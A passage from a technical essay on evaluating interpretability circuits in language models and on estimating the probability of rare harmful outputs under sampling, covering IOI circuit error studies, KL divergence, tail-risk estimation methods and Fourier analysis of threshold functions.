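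Researchers still need scores to find the activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches for them by gradient descent, and reports an alignment with an IIA of 100%. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but an argmax stays constant until it jumps. When Makelov and colleagues used this method on IOI, they trained their directions on the logit difference and then counted how many answers changed.

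The theory does not require measuring decisions either. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction for any measure of similarity between outputs and any way of summarising it. IIA is the special case that assigns 1 to identical outputs and 0 to all others, then takes the mean. A researcher could use a logit difference instead.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo uses an example to show that a causal explanation can contain too much detail. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. It is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if the question is why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary", a logit difference of exactly 3.56 is too much detail, because the model would also have written "Mary" at 2. The explanation should instead cite whatever kept the difference above zero. However, someone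 who asks why the model was so confident does need the number.

### The model's own mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also explain its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by measuring agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and the prompts that it gets wrong. Write $y$ for the correct answer, $\hat{y}_M$ for the model's choice and $\hat{y}_C$ for the circuit's choice. Their two measures are

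$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y) .$$

Both compare the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer. When the model is wrong, the circuit must give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing. Each answer is the argmax over a fixed list of candidates, which for IOI is the two names.

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 generated IOI test prompts. The tests covered the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC deletes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The results below are for mean ablation.

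| Circuit | Logit difference recovered | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit recovers nearly all of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but when the model outputs the wrong name, the circuit outputs the right one 84.8% of the time. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the most errors but misses more than half of them. It is also far larger than the ACDC circuit, with 6,498 connections against 402.

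Overall agreement would also have hidden this. When errors are weighted by how common they are, the manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of prompts. A trivial program that always outputs the correct name would agree on 99.1%, even though it reproduces none of the model's errors and contains no part of GPT-2.

All three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, errors included, with no bonus for the correct answer. Errors were rare in the search prompts (135 of 13,000), but that does not fully explain why the circuits preserved them less often. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters got 38.4% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

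Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the errors more weight. When errors made up half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The model is right more than 99% of the time on this task, so the loss outweighs the gain.

The gap isn't universal. In another task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates, and is wrong on 35% of prompts. The EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, although it recovered only 0.651 of the logit difference. The manual circuit recovered 1.017 of the logit difference but reproduced only 35.8% of the errors. A researcher choosing by logit difference would have picked the circuit that is worse at explaining why the model fails.

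### Courtney's bone

Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to put back into the manual IOI circuit to find out what it was missing. The search rewarded agreement on errors, and penalised both large losses of agreement on correct answers and the size of the addition. It selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the prompt. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors.

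| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| With the 63 additions | 98.93% | 75.11% |
| With a constant added to the wrong name's logit | 98.93% | 20.44% |
| With random additions of the same kind | not given | 17.33–41.33% |

The most important comparison is with a constant shift. Because the manual circuit favours the correct name, shifting every logit difference towards the wrong name by the same amount might be enough to recover the errors. Zhang and colleagues chose a shift that lost as many correct answers as the 63 additions did, and it recovered few errors. The restored heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

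The researchers traced some of this information to the object in the sentence. One prompt reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and GPT-2 small scores "Courtney" above the correct name, "Sara". The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the manual circuit had missed. For each error, the researchers gave the added heads information from a copy of the prompt with a snack as the object, and left the rest of the computation on the original prompt. The circuit switched back to the correct name on 107 of the 137.

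The object seems to act largely through the S-Inhibition heads, which normally make later heads attend less to the repeated name. When the researchers held the output of those heads fixed during the swap, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. When they copied only the changed S-Inhibition signal into the manual circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The object also acts separately through five heads in the first layer, which alter how later heads find the correct name. This effect alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

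Nobody yet knows why GPT-2 small makes mistakes when the object is a bone, but the finding changes the explanation of the task. The procedure that Wang and colleagues described doesn't use the object, so it is a good account of why the model is usually right but doesn't explain its errors well.

The improvement requires a more complex circuit. The manual circuit consists of 26 heads at particular positions, and the extended one has 89 such parts. The extended circuit reproduces 137 more errors but loses 106 correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was larger, at 0.85 percentage points instead of 0.41. Whether the 63 extra parts are useful enough to include depends on whether the researcher needs to understand failures, which is often the reason to study a model's internals.

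### Are errors just close calls?

A defender of scores could reasonably reply that a model's errors may tend to be close calls, where a small difference between circuit and model is enough to change the answer. A circuit could then track the logits closely on every input and still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether differences in margin explain why circuits agree with the model less often on its errors than on its correct answers. They paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's. On the science questions, margins often explained most of the gap. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but on only 46.7% of the correct answers with matching margins. Some gaps remained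 after matching, such as those of 15 to 21 percentage points for Gemma 2 on the easier questions, at three circuit sizes.

The reply fails on IOI. Of the 884 errors, 805 could be matched with correct answers, and the manual circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors. Matching shrank the gap for the EAP-IG circuit from 57 percentage points to about 40, but hardly changed the gaps for the other three circuits. If a circuit's logit differences were the model's plus random error, the circuit would reverse narrow successes about as often as narrow failures. The manual circuit keeps nearly all of the narrow successes and reverses most of the narrow failures, so its departures from the model favour the correct name.

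Still, a researcher could have found this bias with scores, by comparing logit differences on the model's errors alone. Averaging over all prompts hid it. If a circuit shifted all 884 errors by a full logit and matched the model exactly on every other prompt, the mean over 100,000 prompts would change by less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues have a strong case against using the average logit difference as the only test of a finished circuit. Their case against scores in general is weaker, although finding the right prompts to examine required counting decisions.

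### Choosing between two circuits

Researchers also use scores to choose between circuits, and a score that prefers the wrong one will mislead them even if their search has found the right one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens. (The two papers share six researchers, so they are not independent evidence.)

A larger circuit will naturally tend to preserve more of the model's behaviour, so they compared only circuits of the same size. For each circuit they measured two things on separate prompts. The score $F$ was the negative KL divergence, which is higher when the circuit's output distribution is closer to the model's. The behavioural measure $Q$ was the share of new prompts on which the circuit and the model gave the same answer. On one task, where the model completes a year that must be later than another year, $Q$ was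 instead the share of valid completions. Call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better one, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. The score misranks the pair if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B) .$$

They ran four search methods 30 times each on IOI and three other tasks for pretrained language models. The methods were ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler gradient method) and Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep). They then compared the distinct circuits each method found for each task, and repeated the comparison with the logit difference as the score. The table gives the share of circuit pairs that each score misranked when activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. The logit-difference figures for individual methods come from adding up the per-task counts in the paper's appendix.

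| Search method | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 23.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 8.4% |
| All four | 18.0% | 16.4% |

On these tasks the logit difference did slightly better than KL divergence. On ten semi-synthetic models that other researchers had built to contain known circuits, it did much worse, misranking 21.7% of pairs against 8.7% for KL divergence. This may be partly because Geng and colleagues score a circuit by its own logit difference in favour of the correct answer, so a circuit that exaggerates the correct answer beats one that matches the model. Mueller and colleagues' distance measure penalises departures from the model in either direction. None of the three scores in this comparison (the third was a difference in probabilities) does that for the logit difference.

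Most of the misranked pairs were also nearly tied. When KL divergence chose the worse circuit in the four language-model tasks, the median loss in $Q$ was 0.67 percentage points. On IOI, $Q$ is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each), so 0.67 points is two answers. With another 100 prompts, many of these pairs might well come out in the other order. The loss reached five points in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs, or about 0.7% of all the pairs compared. The range of 13.2–24.4% is a fair count of disagreements between the two measures, but it overstates how often KL divergence would lead a researcher to choose a much worse circuit.

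Larger losses occur when the ablation is harsher. When activations were replaced with zeros instead of activations from other prompts, 9.5% of the pairs were misranked with a loss of at least five points. Geng and colleagues also built circuits without a search, by swapping some connections in published circuits for others. On the task with years, KL divergence misranked 4.4% of the pairs of these circuits when the replacement values came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the better-scoring circuit's share of valid completions was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

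### Blaming the ablation

That comparison changed only the replacement values and kept the same circuits, score formula and measure of behaviour, which suggests that much of the fault lies in the ablation. A circuit's components take input from the rest of the model, so when a researcher overwrites the rest, the components compute on inputs they would never normally receive. One circuit may perform better on those inputs than another without describing the model better.

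Geng and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points and misranked on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals at some of the connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recomputed the score. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and counted a success only if the same restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component.

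This is good evidence that the ablation contributes to the wrong choices. It also suggests that the score is only partly at fault, since the same formula gave the right ranking once its inputs were closer to normal. But the evidence is weaker than 96 out of 100 suggests, because restored signals can supply information that a circuit would not compute for itself. Geng and colleagues also ran no random controls, so we don't know how often an arbitrary change of similar size would have reversed the ranking. With 50 attempts at pairs that are often close, this could happen fairly often, although requiring each repair to hold on new prompts rules out the weakest successes.

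Measures of decisions also depend on the choice of ablation, because a researcher can't run a circuit alone without replacing the rest of the model with something. $Q$, the measure used in this study, is the agreement of an ablated circuit whose replacement values come from other prompts. The manual IOI circuit reproduces 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors when the replacement values are averages, 40.6% when they come from another prompt, and 10.0% when they are constants that Zhang and colleagues trained to keep the output close to the model's. The share of the logit difference it recovers falls from 0.956 with averages to 0.644 with values from another prompt. So changing only the ablation can make the same circuit look better on errors and worse on scores.

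The word "misranking" is also somewhat circular. Geng and colleagues call a circuit better when it makes the same choice as the model more often, and then find that a score based on probabilities sometimes ranks another circuit higher. They acknowledge that the two measures needn't agree, since a tiny change near a threshold can flip an answer while a large change elsewhere can leave it the same. Someone who cares about the model's probabilities could conclude from the same pairs of circuits that ranking by matching choices puts the worse circuit first.

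## The case for measuring the whole output distribution

Deployed chatbots usually sample, so they don't always output the token with the highest logit. Someone who asks the same question twice can get two different answers, and both may differ from the one greedy decoding would give. For a model used this way, the natural target is the full output distribution. If only some outputs matter, the target can be the probability of a defined event, such as "the answer gives usable instructions for something dangerous".

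### Ten logits behind

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, one harmless and one harmful, and the harmful one is 10 logits behind. Greedy decoding never picks it. Sampling picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{10}} \approx 0.000045 ,$$

or about 4.5 times in 100,000 independent draws. The chance of at least one harmful token in those 100,000 draws is 98.9%. A test of greedy decisions gives this model a clean result, and it would do the same if the gap were a single logit, in which case sampling would pick the harmful token 27% of the time.

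These figures assume a temperature of 1. The temperature $T$ is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}} .$$

Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling every gap between logits, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

| Temperature | Probability of the harmful token | Expected number in 100,000 draws |
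|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000000002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.7 | 0.0000006 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.0013 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 669 |

The logits are the same in every row, but the harmful token is about three million times as likely in the bottom row as in the top row. The output distribution therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Some settings also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which would make the harmful token's probability exactly zero here. Without such a cut-off, every token keeps some probability, because an exponential is never zero. We can then claim only that a given token's probability is below some ceiling, not that the model will never output it.

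A single logit difference determines the whole output distribution only when there are just two tokens. Suppose there is one harmless token and 1,000 harmful ones, each 10 logits behind it. The chance of sampling a harmful token is 4.3%, far higher than it would be with only one harmful token at the same logit difference.

### Over a whole answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt $c$ and the tokens before it:

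$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) .$$

If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the exact answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. Greedy decoding would produce this answer every time, but sampling would produce it less often than it picks the harmful token in the first example. The greedy answer can therefore account for a very small part of the model's output distribution.

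Long harmful answers can be probable enough to matter, because often only the first step is unlikely. If the model gives the harmful first token a probability of 0.000045 and each of the next 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, that exact text has a probability of about 0.0000055. Every other wording of the same content adds to the total probability of that content. A long answer also has many places where it could become harmful. If each of 500 positions has an independent 0.000045 chance of a harmful turn, the chance of at least one is 2.2%.

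### KL divergence

To compare a circuit with a model over the whole vocabulary, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ for the circuit's, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Each token counts in proportion to $P(t)$, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result.

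The search method ACDC, introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), normally uses this measure. It removes a connection if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, used a threshold of 0.03 to look for the IOI circuit in small models trained on children's stories. The 2023 paper tried several metrics and found KL divergence the simplest and the most robust across tasks. With KL divergence, ACDC found only heads in the known circuit on IOI, but it did less well on completing Python documentation. Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence also needs no labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, reports that KL divergence remains the most common choice for ACDC, with task-specific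 metrics such as the logit difference as the alternative.

KL divergence also has the advantage of penalising a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", the only other candidate is "John", and the model's logit difference between them is 2. Leaving out a head that raises the difference might reduce it to 1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.067. Leaving out a head that lowers the difference might increase it to 3, which gives 0.041. Heimersheim and Nanda describe KL divergence as a proposed way to deal with heads that lower the right answer's score, with the drawback of "tracking lots of variation we may not care about".

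In the earlier example, a head adds 1 to every name's logit and so raises "Mary" from 49% to 71%. Removing the head leaves the logit difference unchanged but gives a KL divergence of 0.11, nearly four times the threshold of 0.03, so ACDC would keep the head's connection to the output. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question, because the head helps explain why the model writes a name rather than "the" or "him".

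KL divergence has the opposite problem with rare harms, which it hardly registers. In the two-token model, the harmful token has a probability of 0.000045. If a circuit makes that token a hundred times as likely, the KL divergence is only 0.0043, a seventh of the threshold. The divergence is small even on the prompt where the harm occurs, because the harmless token has nearly all of the probability and its share barely changes.

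Averaging over prompts can also hide a large failure on a single prompt. Suppose a circuit matches the model exactly on 999 prompts out of 1,000. On the last one, the model is almost certain of a particular token, such as the first word of a refusal, and the circuit gives that token a probability of 0.000045. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 10, but the average is only 0.01. Reporting the largest divergence next to the average would expose this failure if the prompt is in the test set, but it would not expose the hundredfold increase in a rare token's probability. A circuit with a low average divergence can also fail to reproduce the model's ordinary mistakes. For example, circuits found by KL divergence missed most of GPT-2 small's errors on IOI.

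### Outputs too rare to sample

For rare harms, it therefore makes more sense to estimate the probability of the harm directly. Plain sampling is rarely enough, because an event with a probability of one in a billion will almost never occur in a test of 65,000 runs, and seeing no occurrences is just as consistent with a probability of one in a trillion.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested better methods on cases where they knew the right answers. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight recipes for random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish tokens. To measure how often a random prompt would make a given token the argmax, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per recipe. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in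 100,000, and used each method to estimate these probabilities from 65,536 runs of the model.

The models decode greedily, so the only randomness comes from the prompts. The experiment therefore gives the probability of a decision over a set of inputs, not the chance that a sampling model says something unusual in reply to one fixed prompt.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution $q$ that favours the target token $t$ and then corrects for the change. With $p$ for the original distribution of prompts and $M(x)$ for the token the model outputs on prompt $x$,

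$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right] .$$

When a prompt that $q$ makes 1,000 times as likely produces the target, it counts for only a thousandth as much. One version of this importance sampling adjusts each position in the prompt separately, using the gradient of the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

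The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, can work without finding a prompt that produces the target. The simpler one records the target's logit minus the highest logit on ordinary prompts, fits a bell curve to these differences, and estimates how often they would reach zero. The other splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any prompt with the second part from any prompt, so $n$ prompts yield $n^2$ artificial samples, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536.

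Both versions of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. The version that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the version that uses a random walk did better on the larger ones. This may be because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling only works if the search finds prompts that trigger the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but estimating that hash's probability is easy if one treats the outputs as random. They also acknowledge that the tokens in their experiment's prompts were independent of each other, unlike those in real text, and that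 a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

Their comparison also depends on how one scores an estimate. They use a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat{p}$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1 .$$

The loss Wu and Hilton used is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have those answers in a real deployment. Their own loss stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

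Parulekar and Liu also propose a new method, which splits a rare event into stages and works on activations instead of prompts. If a tenth of the cases that reach each stage pass it, one in a billion pass all nine, and a few hundred samples per stage are enough to estimate each pass rate. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the $n^2$ method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the $n^2$ method could win, because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator may therefore depend on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. The new method also relies on a fitted model of what activations normally look like, and a poor fit in the tail will bias the result.

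*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to current commercial models. Its method works through random prompts in stages and needs only the text of the replies. Eshra and colleagues measured how often ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies, which waste computing power, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. They also measured endless repetition in the open-weight models. The prompts are strings of tokens produced by a fixed mathematical recipe, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often real users would see these failures. The probabilities are mainly useful for comparing models on the same footing. This study uses greedy decoding throughout, so it too measures decisions over a distribution of prompts.

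### Ten thousand answers to one question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study the other source of randomness, sampling. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the training. For each request they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1, and another language model judged which were harmful.

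| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This is the best evidence for the third view, because these are real models and their greedy answers give a very different impression of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding, but Llama can give a harmful answer to 10 percentage points more of the requests. The second column doesn't show how often harm would occur in use, however, because it counts a request the same whether one answer in 10,000 was harmful or half of them were.

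Angell and colleagues therefore estimate a probability for each request, again with importance sampling. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates mostly agreed with the 10,000-sample figures and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

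They also found that the probability of a harmful answer to one request is a poor guide to the probability for its paraphrases. When another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 0.00000014 in the original wording to 0.0014 in the worst rewording, a ten-thousandfold increase. A developer who wants to know the risk in deployment therefore has to consider the range of requests people might make as well as the model's possible answers.

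### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can test perhaps a thousand queries before release, and then users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the larger risk from the smaller test. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

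$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i) .$$

Recording only decisions hides the differences among a hundred refusals. One of those queries may have had a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer and another one in a trillion, and these differences make a forecast possible. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They assume, based on the statistics of extreme values, that $-\ln p$ for the worst query in $n$ falls as a power of $n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $e^{-20}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $e^{-16}$. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by 0.8, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is $e^{-10.24}$, or about 0.000036. That is close to the probability of the harmful token 10 logits behind, and about 17,000 times the worst probability in the first 100.

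They tested this on Claude models from 2024 with automatically written queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. They came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate would give a developer false confidence.

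In most of these tests, "the behaviour" was one exact sentence, because calculating a model's probability for a fixed text takes little compute. The same information in another word order didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but probabilities below 0.2% can't be measured with 500 answers, so this test covered much more common events. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could extend such tests to rarer events, since it estimates small probabilities for harmful answers in any wording.

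All of these forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries differ. Users who want harmful answers will keep the wordings that work, and the results on paraphrases suggest that this shift in queries could matter more than the extrapolation error.

### The judge's threshold

Whether an answer is harmful almost always depends on the whole text rather than a single token, so a person or a program has to read the answer and judge it. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for the harmful requests scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. An answer that scores 0.5 therefore adds nothing to the estimated risk, however often the model writes it. Measuring the output distribution still requires a threshold, but on the judge's scores instead of the model's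 logits.

When harmful answers are rare, a judge's false alarms can also outnumber them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A perfectly safe model that answers each request 10,000 times would then appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the requests. On Olmo-3-7B, the real judge flagged an answer to only 17.9% of requests, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about one in 50,000, if that rate was the same for every request. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for most of the much higher figure for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers. Comparing the importance-sampling estimates with the 10,000-sample figures can't reveal such mistakes, because Angell and colleagues used the same judge for both.

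Wu and Hilton suggest that their framework could cover complex events in the same way. For example, one could define "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and counting the cases where its reply ends with "YES". The probability of buggy code would then depend on a second language model's threshold for answering "YES".

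## How much complexity a threshold adds

Greedy decoding between two tokens applies a threshold of zero to the logit difference, much as a judge applies a threshold to its harm ratings. Although a threshold discards information, explaining the decision can require a far longer list than explaining the score if the explanation has to list which inputs matter together. For example, when three inputs each add a fixed amount to a score, their contributions to the score don't depend on each other, but the inputs interact in the decision because whether one of them changes the answer depends on what the other two add.

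A threshold function is a yes-or-no function that equals the sign of a polynomial score. Mathematicians have studied linear threshold functions, where the score is a weighted sum, since the 1960s, and they know fairly precisely how many interactions a threshold creates. Their theorems mostly assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is rarely true of features in a language model.

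### Writing a decision as a polynomial

Suppose there are $n$ inputs, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and each is +1 or −1. An input could record whether a prompt has some feature, or whether a researcher has restored a particular attention head. A Boolean function $f$ turns the inputs into a decision, which is also +1 or −1. There is exactly one way to write $f$ as a sum of products in which no input appears twice:

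$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

This is the Fourier expansion of $f$. The sum runs over all sets $S$ of inputs, and $\hat{f}(S)$ is the coefficient of their product. The formula for the coefficients, as set out by Grebennikov (2026), in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*, is

$$\hat{f}(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(x) \prod_{i \in S} x_i\Big] ,$$

where the average gives all $2^n$ combinations equal weight. The formula works because two different products, multiplied together, average to zero, while a product times itself is always 1. A term with two or more inputs is an interaction.

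Take the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, whose sign is a majority vote. The coefficients of the vote are:

- For $x_1$ alone, 1/2. It sides with the majority unless $x_2$ and $x_3$ both oppose it, which happens a quarter of the time, and 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The same goes for $x_2$ and $x_3$.
- For the constant and each pair, 0. Flipping all three inputs reverses the vote but leaves $x_1x_2$ unchanged, so the positive and negative cases cancel.
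- For all three together, −1/2. The product equals the vote when the inputs are unanimous (a quarter of the time) and has the opposite sign when they split two to one, and 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

The decision is therefore

$$\text{sgn}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The decision has one interaction, the cubic term, while the score has none. Half the sum of the votes is 3/2 for a unanimous yes and 1/2 for a two-to-one yes, but the decision has to be 1 in both cases. Subtracting half the product of the votes lowers the 3/2 to 1 and raises the 1/2 to 1.

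The degree of $f$ is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. The weight at degree $k$ is the sum of the squared coefficients for sets of that size:

$$\deg f = \max\{|S| : \hat{f}(S) \neq 0\}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{|S| = k} \hat{f}(S)^2 .$$

The weights of a decision always add up to 1. The three-way vote has $W_1 = 3/4$ and $W_3 = 1/4$, so three quarters of its weight is at degree 1.

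Degree and weight describe the formula. Two other quantities describe how the decision behaves when its inputs change, and Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues (2009), in *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*, define both. The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the decision. With $x^{(i)}$ for $x$ with its $i$th entry flipped,

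$$\text{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)})] = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat{f}(S)^2 .$$

Adding up the influences of all the inputs gives the total influence, $\sum_k k\,W_k$, which is also the average degree of a term when each term counts by its weight. In the three-way vote each input has influence 1/2, and the total is 3/2. (Grebennikov's definition makes the influence of a ±1 function four times as large.)

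Noise sensitivity measures what happens when many inputs may change at once. Flip each input independently with probability $\delta$ and call the result $y$. Then

$$\text{NS}_\delta(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq f(y)] = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_k (1 - 2\delta)^k\, W_k\Big) .$$

The factor $(1-2\delta)^k$ shrinks as $k$ grows, so decisions with more weight at high degrees are more sensitive to noise. At $\delta = 0.1$, the three-way vote changes 13.6% of the time, compared with 10% for a decision that copies one input.

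### The four heads, expanded

A slightly larger example uses the four equal attention heads from earlier, each of which added 0.8 to a logit difference of −2.0. Let $x_i$ be +1 if head $i$ has its clean output and −1 if it doesn't. The logit difference is then $-0.4 + 0.4(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, and the model writes "Mary" only when at least three heads are restored. Because the heads are interchangeable, all products of the same number of $x_i$ have the same coefficient.

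| Heads in the product | Number of such products | Coefficient in the logit difference | Coefficient in the probability of "Mary" | Coefficient in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.414 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.086 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.375 |

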